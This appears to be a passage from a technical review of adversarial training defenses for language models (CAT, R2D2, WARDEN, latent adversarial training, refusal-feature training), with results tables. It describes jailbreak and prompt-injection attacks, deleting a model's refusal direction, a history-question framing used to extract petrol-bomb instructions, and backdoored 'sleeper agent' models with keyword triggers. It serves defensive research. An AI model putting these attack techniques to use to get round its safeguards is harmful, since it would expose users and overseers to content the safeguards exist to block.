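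The frozen copy receives the clean request, while the model in training receives the perturbed one. Xhonneux and colleagues chose this setup because training became unstable when they perturbed the input to both. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) later gave a reason for the same choice in a defense against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. An ideal model would respond to the tampered text exactly as the original model responds to the clean text, so the clean response is the right reference. Changing the reference in this way reduced attack success rates by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The attacks used in training were ordinary text, but the argument does not depend on the type of attack.

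### R2D2 and the cost of training on real text

The main earlier method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), trains on GCG suffixes. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in the HarmBench paper a few months before CAT. A single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took them 20 minutes, far too long to run a new one at every training step, so they kept a pool of 180 requests with suffixes. Each training step draws eight of these, improves their suffixes with five GCG steps against the current model, then updates the weights. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the suffixes to keep them varied.

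R2D2 also combines a toward loss, an away loss and a loss on ordinary conversations, but its away loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. The slope of this loss with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p = 1%. R2D2's away loss therefore has little effect once the harmful answer is unlikely, whereas CAT's away loss, log p, keeps a slope of 1 until the cut-off. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version with their continuous attack and could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

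For each adversarial example, R2D2 runs five GCG steps with 513 evaluations each, which takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes. CAT and CAPO need ten forward and ten backward passes, so R2D2 needs about 128 times as many in total. For the whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues counted about 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Their headline figure of a 299-fold saving compares R2D2 with CAPO, and the same counts give a factor of about 708 for CAT.

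These factors are probably too high. Xhonneux and colleagues assumed 2,000 training steps with 32 harmful examples each, based on R2D2's public code, while the HarmBench paper reports 500 steps with eight. With the smaller numbers, R2D2 needs about 10.5 million passes, 19 times CAPO's total and 45 times CAT's. The ratio is smaller still when measured in processor time. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100 processors, or 128 processor-hours, and *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports about 13 for CAT on a model of the same size. Continuous training clearly takes much less compute, but the reduction in practice may be closer to tenfold than to three-hundredfold.

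### Results on five models

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The radius was 0.05 of the average embedding length for Mistral and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr. For Gemma and Phi-3 under CAT, the paper's text gives 0.1 but its list of settings gives 0.3. The researchers attacked each model with 40 requests from the HarmBench test set. To check for excessive refusal, they also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style, such as "Tell me a story". MT-Bench, in the last column below, scores the quality of a model's conversation out of 10.

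| Model | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.8 |
| Gemma with CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Gemma with CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.1 |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.4 |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.7 |
| Mistral with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.8 |
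| Mistral with CAPO | 20% | 7.5% | 64% | 5.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.3 |
| Zephyr with CAT | 5% | 10% | 97.5% | 5.5 |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 0% | 97.5% | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 with CAT | 5% | 0% | 95% | 6.0 |

CAT cut the success of GCG on every model, although its training data contained no GCG suffixes. It also stopped an attack that puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request, cutting its success rate from 97.5% to zero on Zephyr and from 100% to zero on Mistral. The training therefore helped against attacks outside the ball, since both attacks add text to the request instead of slightly perturbing its embeddings.

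CAT did worst against PAIR, an attack that rewrites the whole request. PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of requests for Mistral and 40% for Phi-3, the same as before training. CAPO reduced these rates to 7.5% and 0%, but Mistral then refused about a third of the harmless requests.

The comparison with R2D2 on Zephyr is uncertain because the reported results conflict. The text of the paper gives PAIR a success rate of 10% against CAT and 40% against R2D2. The paper's table and chart give 60% for R2D2, and the chart gives 0% for CAT. CAT does better in all of these versions. But when *MixAT* repeated the test with the released models, R2D2 did better, with PAIR succeeding on 7.5% of requests against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. PAIR's success rate depends on which model does the rewriting and how many attempts it gets, which may explain why the results differ so much.

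Testing on only 40 requests adds to the uncertainty, since each successful attack changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. An observed rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 24%, and a model that complies with 7% of such requests would still show no successful attacks in about one test out of 18. Changes such as the fall in GCG's success rate on Zephyr from 75% to 5% are far too large to be chance, but differences of one or two requests mean little.

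Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, fell by at most four points. But the standard version of MMLU doesn't use the chat format that triggers refusals. When Xhonneux and colleagues used the chat format, Zephyr with CAT refused 217 of 5,700 questions and Zephyr with R2D2 refused 308, while the original model refused none. On MT-Bench, which does use the chat format, CAT lowered the score of every model except Llama 2 by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

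Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the trained models with embedding perturbations of unlimited size, and the attack broke all of them. They ran this check because some defenses only make the gradients useless to the attacker, without removing the weakness. The attack's success suggests that the gradients were still informative. The trained models did resist perturbations inside the ball better than the original models. CAT does little to stop an attacker who has the weights and ignores the radius, so its value depends on how well it resists attacks made through text input.

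### Which parts of the training matter

Fine-tuning on refusals might make a model safer even without an attack during training. To test this, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 with the CAPO loss but no perturbation. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3, a difference of one request in each case. With the perturbation, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3. This is the best evidence in the paper that the continuous attack itself makes the models more robust to text attacks.

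The attack used in training doesn't have to be strong. A version of CAPO whose attack takes a single step, equal in length to the perturbation radius, reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. The one-step version lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points, slightly more than the 1.4 points lost with ten steps. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on one model with one attack, so the result doesn't establish that one step is enough in general.

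They then varied the radius and β across seven Gemma models. They measured robustness by the GCG loss, which is how improbable the attacker's target answer remains after the GCG attack, so a higher loss means a more robust model. According to the main text, a larger radius and a smaller β both increased robustness and reduced utility. At the extreme, the GCG loss reached about 14.9 while the MMLU score fell to zero. Random guessing would score about 25%, so this model had stopped giving usable answers.

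The evidence on the radius is inconsistent, however. The paper's appendix describes the opposite trend, with the GCG loss falling and MMLU rising as the radius grows from 0.0125 to 0.1. This is probably a slip, because training against a larger ball is harder, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound on robustness that improves with the radius. But the main Gemma model, trained with a radius of 0.1, scored 37.5% on MMLU, which doesn't fit a trend that ends at zero for that radius. Either another setting differed between the experiments or a label is wrong. It seems clear from the seven models that robustness reduces utility, but we can't reliably tell from the paper how much utility is lost at a given radius.

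### The correlation of 0.99

Xhonneux and colleagues also report that the loss under a continuous attack and the loss under GCG have a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). They conclude that robustness to continuous attacks can be a reliable proxy for robustness to discrete ones. The paper does not state how many models this calculation used, but the correlation and p-value together imply four.

The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the two quantities were unrelated. It depends only on the correlation r and the number of points. For four points, the standard test gives p = 1 − |r|, so a p-value of 0.0075 means r = 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. Only four points fit these values, because any correlation that rounds to 0.99 would give a p-value above 0.06 with three points and about 0.002 or less with five. The paper's chart of the radius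 experiment also shows four models, with radii of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1.

So the correlation most likely comes from four copies of the same Gemma model that differ only in the training radius. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to almost 1. The model with a GCG loss of 14.9 and an MMLU score of zero also appears to be one of the four. A model that can't answer multiple-choice questions will probably resist any attempt to extract a particular answer, whether through embeddings or text. One such outlier, far from the other three points, can produce a correlation near 1. The result shows that, for this model, training with different radii moved both losses in the same direction. It does not show that a continuous attack can rank different models or defenses.

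Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) later tested that claim in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. They ran six text attacks on 33 models, using 300 harmful requests and up to 727 attack prompts per request, and counted a request as broken if any prompt worked. The success rate of an embedding attack correlated at 0.87 with that of the six attacks together, and the embedding attack took 5 seconds per request instead of about 29 minutes.

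This is much stronger support, although many of the 33 models are variants of Llama 3 8B and none of them is large. But asking the harmful question without any attack predicted the models' ranking even better. Across model families, its rank correlation with the six attacks was 0.94, against 0.79 for embedding attacks and 0.90 for prefilling, the two other tests that take little compute. Embedding attacks may therefore predict the results of text attacks largely because some models are more willing to comply in general. The experiment without perturbations is better evidence that training against embedding attacks helps, because it changes only the attack.

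### Giving more weight to the hard examples

CAT and CAPO average the loss over the harmful examples in a batch, so a few requests on which the model fails badly can get lost among many that it already refuses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed the average and left everything else alone. Their method, WARDEN, gives example i, with loss Lᵢ, a weight proportional to

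exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ))

where κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A smaller λ puts more weight on the hardest examples. To choose λ, WARDEN sets a limit η on how far the weights may depart from equal ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It then minimizes

λη + (λ + κ) · log [average of exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ))]

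The result is the highest average loss that any weighting within the limit can produce, minus a small penalty. This gives adversarial training a second ball, around the mix of training examples, in addition to the one around each embedding.

If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, a plain average gives each a weight of 25%. With η = 0.1, the setting Zhang and colleagues used most often, the example with a loss of 3 gets about 46% and the others 18% each.

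They retrained CAT and CAPO with the public code, then added WARDEN. The table shows results for the version that solves for λ again at every step. The average covers plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model and method | Average ASR, before → after | GCG, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, CAT | 7.5% → 6.3% | 22.5% → 20% | 90% → 97.5% |
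| Zephyr, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 22.5% → 5% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral, CAT | 10% → 5.8% | 32.5% → 17.5% | 100% → 95% |
| Mistral, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 55% → 27.5% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Llama 2, CAT | 10.6% → 6.5% | 32.5% → 20% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Llama 2, CAPO | 0% → 0.1% | 0% → 0% | 85% → 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% → 4.5% | 22.5% → 17.5% | 100% → 100% |

The clearest gain is for CAPO on Mistral, where the average attack success rate fell by more than half with almost no extra refusals. CAPO had a similar gain on Zephyr, but the share of harmless requests answered fell sharply, to less than half. Another version of WARDEN, which learns λ gradually, stopped every attack on Llama 3 but cut the share of harmless requests answered from 100% to 65%.

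The weighting needs careful tuning. In further tests with CAPO on Mistral, a limit near 0.1 worked best and larger limits did worse, perhaps because they concentrated training on too few examples. With λ fixed at 5, the average success rate was 53.6%, higher than for CAPO without WARDEN.

WARDEN's gains are partly gains over weak baselines, because some of the "before" figures are much worse than the original results. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that CAT cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 42.5% to 5%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GCG's success rate was 32.5% both for the original Llama 2 and after retraining with CAT. Mistral retrained with CAPO still complied with 67.5% of harmful requests that came with no attack. The CAPO paper leaves a placeholder where the value of β for Mistral should be, so anyone repeating that experiment has to guess it. Zhang and colleagues also left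 out PAIR, the attack that CAT resisted least, and they acknowledge that reweighting known examples gives no guarantee against very different attacks.

### Larger and newer models

Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to go beyond 7 billion parameters, but CAT seems to protect larger models unevenly too. *MixAT* later applied it to Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and found much the same pattern as on Mistral. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 5% and 12.5% respectively, while PAIR still succeeded 72.5% and 65% of the time.

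In October 2026, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on continuous attacks to defend against prompt injection, but the method did not help. They inserted ten extra vectors into the malicious text, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and", and optimized them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injected instruction. After this training, injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, depending on the position of the vectors and the number of steps, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text alone. The most robust continuous version scored only 25.9% on a harder variant of MMLU, while the version trained with five attack steps instead of ten scored 45.2%.

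This doesn't refute CAT, because the setup was different. The attack added vectors to the text instead of moving the existing embeddings within a ball, the loss was a preference loss with the attacked text as its reference, and the baseline left little room for improvement. Still, ten attack steps gave lower success rates than five at every position, so a stronger continuous attack might have done better but reduced utility further.

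Chen and colleagues went back to training on attacks in real text. For each training example, a second language model had up to 240 attempts to write a successful injection. They ran this search against Llama 3.1 8B, saved the results and reused them to train Qwen3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters. In a test that allowed 800 attempts per task, attacks succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier defense of this kind. The main argument for continuous training is that attacks in real text take too much computation to train on. Reusing saved attacks weakens this argument because one search can be used to train many models.

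## What changes when the perturbation moves into the hidden layers?

CAT perturbs the vectors that stand for single tokens. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses the same min-max scheme but perturbs the residual stream after one or more layers, where each vector also reflects what the model has computed about the rest of the prompt. Researchers had tried this on image classifiers since at least 2018, often to get ordinary norm-ball robustness with less compute. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) aimed to protect models against failures that developers had not found before release, rather than against an attacker who can edit activations.

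One hypothesis is that hidden layers represent a prompt in a more compressed and abstract form than its words do. Suppose a model stops refusing whenever its layer 16 activations move along a direction that represents "this is fiction". Thousands of stories might push the activations that way, and a developer might not have thought of any of them. But a gradient step on the activations can find the direction without a story. A small change in the hidden layers may therefore trigger a failure for which nobody has a prompt, and the developer can then train the model against that failure.

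### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Split the model into two functions. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations at the chosen layer, and the second, g, turns those activations into an output. Casper and colleagues solve

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where y is the desired output. This is untargeted LAT: the attack makes the desired output less likely and does not care what replaces it. The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that δ comes after f and not before it.

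In targeted LAT, which Sheshadri and colleagues introduced for jailbreaks, the attack aims at a specific bad output ỹ:

δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The training step then holds δ* fixed and updates the weights to make y likely again. For jailbreaks, y is a refusal and ỹ is a harmful answer. The attack minimizes −log P(ỹ) − log(1 − P(y)), and the training step minimizes the same expression with y and ỹ swapped. The log(1 − P) term comes from R2D2, and Xhonneux and colleagues could not get it to work with their embedding attack.

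As in CAT, the objective also has a utility loss on harmless prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ordinary conversations for this, but for Llama 3 they penalized departures from the original model's predictions, which generally worked better.

Targeted LAT can also use bad outputs other than dangerous answers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies it to statements from a personality questionnaire. The attack pushes the model to agree with the undesirable statements.

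### Tests against unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama 2 7B. They planted eight backdoors (also called trojans) in each model. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the input. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, which contained no triggers, while applying either random changes to a hidden layer, adversarial changes to the input (pixels or token embeddings), or adversarial changes to a hidden layer (LAT).

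LAT did best on images. Casper and colleagues attacked the classifier with 18 methods not used in training, and plotted accuracy under attack against accuracy on clean images for many saved models. The best trade-offs all came from LAT. It improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs by 68% more than pixel training did. The margin was the same for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features of a scene.

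The gains on text were smaller and less consistent. The text classifier, which detects descriptions of people being injured, did about 1% better with LAT than with embedding training, both on adversarial examples written by people and on backdoors. The Llama 2 experiments used two datasets of good and bad answers and the same eight backdoors. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding training on one dataset but worse on the other.

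Pixel training left most of the saved image classifiers more vulnerable to the 18 other attacks than before. In Llama 2, training with each of the three kinds of perturbation strengthened the backdoors under some settings. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice this.

The choice of layer also mattered a lot. For latent adversarial training (LAT), Casper and colleagues tried several layers for each task and kept those that gave good clean and robust performance: layer 3 of 24 in the text classifier, layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2, and the last layer before pooling in the image classifier. Embedding and pixel training involve no choice of layer, so part of LAT's advantage may come from the extra tuning. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than input training and saw no principled way to choose its perturbation radius. They did not test jailbreaks.

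### Tests against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues ran those tests a few months later and published the work in a journal in 2025. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own L₂ limit. They started from refusal training, which uses the same pairs of refusals and harmful answers without perturbation, and added perturbations to both the embeddings and the hidden layers. The table gives averages over three training runs for Llama 3 8B.

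| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no attack | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

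(AutoPrompt is an older relative of GCG, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers.)

The perturbations helped against every attack but lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement. It cut the success rate of prefilling attacks by 35 points, and the perturbations cut it by another 7. Against PAIR, however, refusal training alone made the model slightly more vulnerable, and only training with perturbations made it less vulnerable.

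The last column of this table combines hidden-layer and embedding perturbations, so it doesn't show how much the hidden layers contributed. In the Llama 2 experiment, which separates the two, adding LAT to embedding training gave the best average robustness of the methods tested. The share of harmless requests answered rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, but the conversation quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.622 to 0.586. The combined method took about a thirty-sixth of the processor time of R2D2 and did at least as well on all but one measure.

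An untargeted version on Llama 3, which only pushed the model away from refusing, resisted attacks about as well as the targeted version in most tests, but much less well against GCG and prefilling. It did less harm to general performance.

The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. With the judge from HarmBench, PAIR succeeded on 54% of requests for the original Llama 3, compared with 8.9% in the table. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the stricter judge for the table, and after reading its verdicts they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed. The ranking of the methods was similar with both judges. The researchers also jailbroke the defended Llama 3 by hand, with a school history question about petrol bombs that went on to ask how people make them.

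### Backdoors and the sleeper-agent problem

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried targeted LAT on five language models that another group had backdoored for a competition. Each model gives harmful answers when a certain keyword appears in the prompt. The researchers assumed that a defender doesn't know the keyword but knows roughly what the bad behavior looks like. They trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, with and without LAT. The LAT runs used unrelated harmful text as the attack's target.

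The scores below come from a reward model, a separate network trained to rate how safe an answer is. Higher is safer.

| Trigger | Before training, with trigger | Ordinary training, with trigger | LAT, with trigger | LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
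| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |

Ordinary training left every backdoor at least partly working, and it made the fifth, triggered by CalatheaOrnata, slightly stronger. LAT weakened the backdoors far more and usually lowered MMLU scores by less than one point. But it did not erase them. In each row, the answers still score lower with the trigger than without it, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice.

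Sheshadri and colleagues suggest, based on these results, that LAT is a solution to the "sleeper agent" problem. The name comes from an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They found that adversarial training could strengthen the hidden behavior instead of removing it.

The experiments support a narrower claim, that LAT looks promising when the behavior is known and the trigger is not. They used keyword backdoors and not Hubinger and colleagues' models, so they don't show that LAT works on a trigger such as a date, which a prompt can convey in many ways. More importantly, targeted LAT needs a specific bad output as its target, which a developer can supply only if they suspect what the hidden behavior is, such as writing harmful text under some unknown condition. Otherwise they are left with untargeted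 LAT, which gave mixed results on Llama 2's backdoors and strengthened them under some settings.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose specific knowledge. Here the attack perturbs the hidden layers to recover that knowledge, and the model learns not to output it despite the perturbation.

Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter. They scored how often its answers revealed familiarity with the books when given ordinary prompts, Spanish prompts, a jailbreak prompt, and prompts containing a summary of the series. In the summary case, which was the hardest, the familiarity score fell from 0.575 to 0.116 with ordinary unlearning and to 0.039 with latent adversarial training. MMLU fell from 46.7% to 45.6% with ordinary unlearning and to 43.9% with latent adversarial training.

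In another experiment, Zephyr 7B was trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology. The original model answered 62.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. A simple method that trains the model to assign lower probability to hazardous texts reduced its accuracy to 37.4%, and adding latent adversarial training (LAT) reduced it to 26.9%.

The knowledge came back easily with retraining. After at most 20 training steps on the same two examples, the version without LAT scored 63.0%, as high as the original, and the version with LAT scored 55.4%. Across all the methods tested, this retraining closed 75% of the gap to the original model for versions without LAT and 60% for versions with it. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, since two examples could hardly have retaught it. LAT suppressed the knowledge more but did little to remove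 it. The same could be true of the backdoors, which the researchers did not try to restore by retraining.

### Removing one direction instead of searching a ball

LAT spends most of its computation on looking for δ. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced the search with a single known direction. Arditi and colleagues had found earlier that year that refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. To compute it, one averages the activations at the last token over many harmful prompts, does the same for harmless prompts, and subtracts:

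r = average of h over harmful prompts − average of h over harmless prompts

If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the attack replaces each activation vector h by

h′ = h − r̂(r̂·h)

This deletes whatever the vector contains along r̂ and leaves everything else alone. The amount deleted depends on the prompt, so there is no radius to choose. (As an attack on a finished model, the researchers' version also adds back the average value for harmless prompts.)

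Yu and colleagues give evidence that ordinary jailbreaks do much the same thing. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks all moved the activations of harmful requests roughly in the direction −r. When the researchers reset the component along r̂ to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. They also argue that removing this direction approximates the worst perturbation available, but their evidence is thin because they compared r̂ with 99 random vectors of the same length, which are very weak attacks in a space of thousands of dimensions. A perturbation found by PGD would have been a better comparison.

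Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is removed in a random share of the examples. The direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, which requires no extra backward passes. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judges.

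| Method | GCG | PAIR | Removing r | MT-Bench | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 7.24 | none |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 6.94 | 22 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 6.54 | 22 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 6.98 | 2.5 |

ReFAT's result in the third column is unsurprising, since the model trained on that attack. Its result against PAIR is more interesting because rewritten requests were CAT's weak point. On Mistral 7B, PAIR succeeded 45.7% of the time against CAT and 21.8% against ReFAT. But CAT and LAT were slightly better than ReFAT against GCG on Llama 3. The LAT model was the one Sheshadri and colleagues had released, which was trained on different data, so small differences in that row are weak evidence about the method.

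The GCG prompts that still worked against ReFAT often made the model answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction r from harmless instructions written in standard English, and they suggest that more varied instructions would help. DeepRefusal, a later method introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), also removes the refusal direction at random during training. The paper reports that removing it too rarely leaves the model vulnerable, while removing it too often makes the model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B, a fixed direction worked better than one recomputed during training when the method was combined with training on answers that begin harmfully.

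### How LAT changes the encoding of refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B. If refusal depends on one direction, one might instead expect LAT to spread it over many, because the attack keeps disturbing the activations in different ways. They used Casper and colleagues' code to train one version of the model with perturbations at layer 4 and another with perturbations of the embeddings. They then worked out which directions accounted for the differences in activations within 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

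LAT concentrated more of the variance in the top two directions. They explained 54% and 20% of it in the LAT model, compared with 49% and 5% in the original model and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model.

This makes refusal easier to remove for an attacker who has the weights. Abbas and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model, deleted it, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. The embedding-trained model refused 38.1%, the original 20.4% and the LAT model 16.9%. The gap between the original and LAT models could be chance (a simple test gives p ≈ 0.15), so it doesn't establish that LAT weakened the model. The gap between the LAT and embedding-trained models is far too large to be chance. Deleting the LAT model's refusal direction also reduced refusal the most in all three models.

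Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different model and targeted LAT. In both studies, training with hidden-layer perturbations protected less well than training with embedding perturbations against an attack that deletes a direction from the hidden layers. This is a little odd, since LAT trains on perturbations to those layers. One possible reason is that deleting the direction at every layer and position is a larger change than the norm ball allowed during training.

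The concentration may also come partly from the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked concentrated refusal directions in a 1-billion-parameter model to refusals that all begin the same way. Training on refusals with varied openings spread the gradients over more directions and made refusal harder to remove. The study did not involve LAT, but it suggests varying the refusal openings in LAT's training data, which would be easy to try.

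### Comparisons from 2026

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, developed a cheaper, low-rank form of LAT for text classifiers. They freeze the whole model and train only a correction at one layer:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R span a small subspace. The correction replaces the part of h in this subspace with a learned value, Wh + b, and leaves the rest unchanged. To save more computation, He and colleagues run PGD on a copy of the model without the least important quarter of its feed-forward neurons, then apply the resulting δ to the full model.

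This cut the computation per training step by 30% on average compared with LAT, and the correction has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. The table gives the success rates of GCG suffixes against classifiers that decide whether a film review is positive.

| Model | No defense | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | Low-rank LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
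| Pythia 1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |

Full LAT performed best on all three models, which is useful evidence because the group that tested it had no stake in the result. But LAT updated every weight, while CAT trained less than 1% as many parameters, so the location of the perturbation may not be the only cause of the difference. The results also may not carry over to chatbots, because a film-review classifier has two possible outputs.

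The low-rank version's effectiveness depended on which tokens and layer it corrected. On the Pythia model, GCG's success rate was 61% when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20. A perturbation at an uncorrected token can still reach the output through attention. Corrections in a very late layer also worked badly, probably because the perturbation had already spread through the network.

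LAT looks less attractive in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), where Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues used it as a baseline for another defense. They trained four chat models with targeted LAT and attacked them with 12 kinds of jailbreak. In the table, the safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, and the instruction score measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, such as a request for a certain format.

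| Model | Safety, before → after | Instructions, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) made Llama 3.1 almost perfectly safe but nearly useless. Its answers to harmful requests scored only 32 out of 100 for fluency, so some of the safety came from broken text rather than refusals. LAT did little damage to Qwen but also protected it much less. MMLU scores on the Gemma models barely reflect the damage, which suggests that the small MMLU losses in the 2024 paper may understate it.

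These losses probably come as much from tuning as from LAT. Assogba and colleagues used an L₂ radius of 6 for all four models, although the length of the activations differs between models. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a suitable radius in each experiment. The objective in the 2026 paper also rewards the model without limit for making the harmful answer less likely and, as written, has no term for harmless conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a similar training loss made models stop answering harmless requests unless they capped it. The Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released had much smaller losses. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it lost 0.7 points on MT-Bench and 2.1 on MMLU, although both losses were larger than for any other defense they tried on that model.

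### Activations that no text can produce

The main objection to latent adversarial training (LAT) is that it may train the model on activations that no prompt can produce. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 2³⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. One layer's activations for such a prompt consist of 81,920 numbers. Even if the perturbation ball allowed each number only two values, it would contain 2⁸¹⁹²⁰ combinations, so almost none of them can come from a prompt of that length.

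When token embeddings are perturbed, the early layers still process the perturbed vectors, so the later activations are ones those layers can produce. A perturbation added at layer 16 bypasses that processing and can combine features that the first 16 layers would never produce together. Training on such perturbations changes the weights to handle these combinations, which may harm the model's behavior on real text.

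Researchers have tried to keep the perturbations realistic. Casper and colleagues clipped every perturbed activation to the range of values in the current batch, which rules out extreme values but not unusual combinations of ordinary ones. They also tried a distance measure that accounts for how much each activation varies, but it made no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues' ellipsoid had the same aim and gave mixed results.

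Casper and colleagues accept that some activations have no corresponding input, and see this as a strength. If developers could list the reachable states that lead to failures, they would already have the prompts and could train on them directly. When they don't know the failures, they have to cover a larger set and hope it includes the dangerous states. If the model behaves well everywhere in the ball, it behaves well on any prompt whose activations fall inside it, including prompts nobody has thought of.

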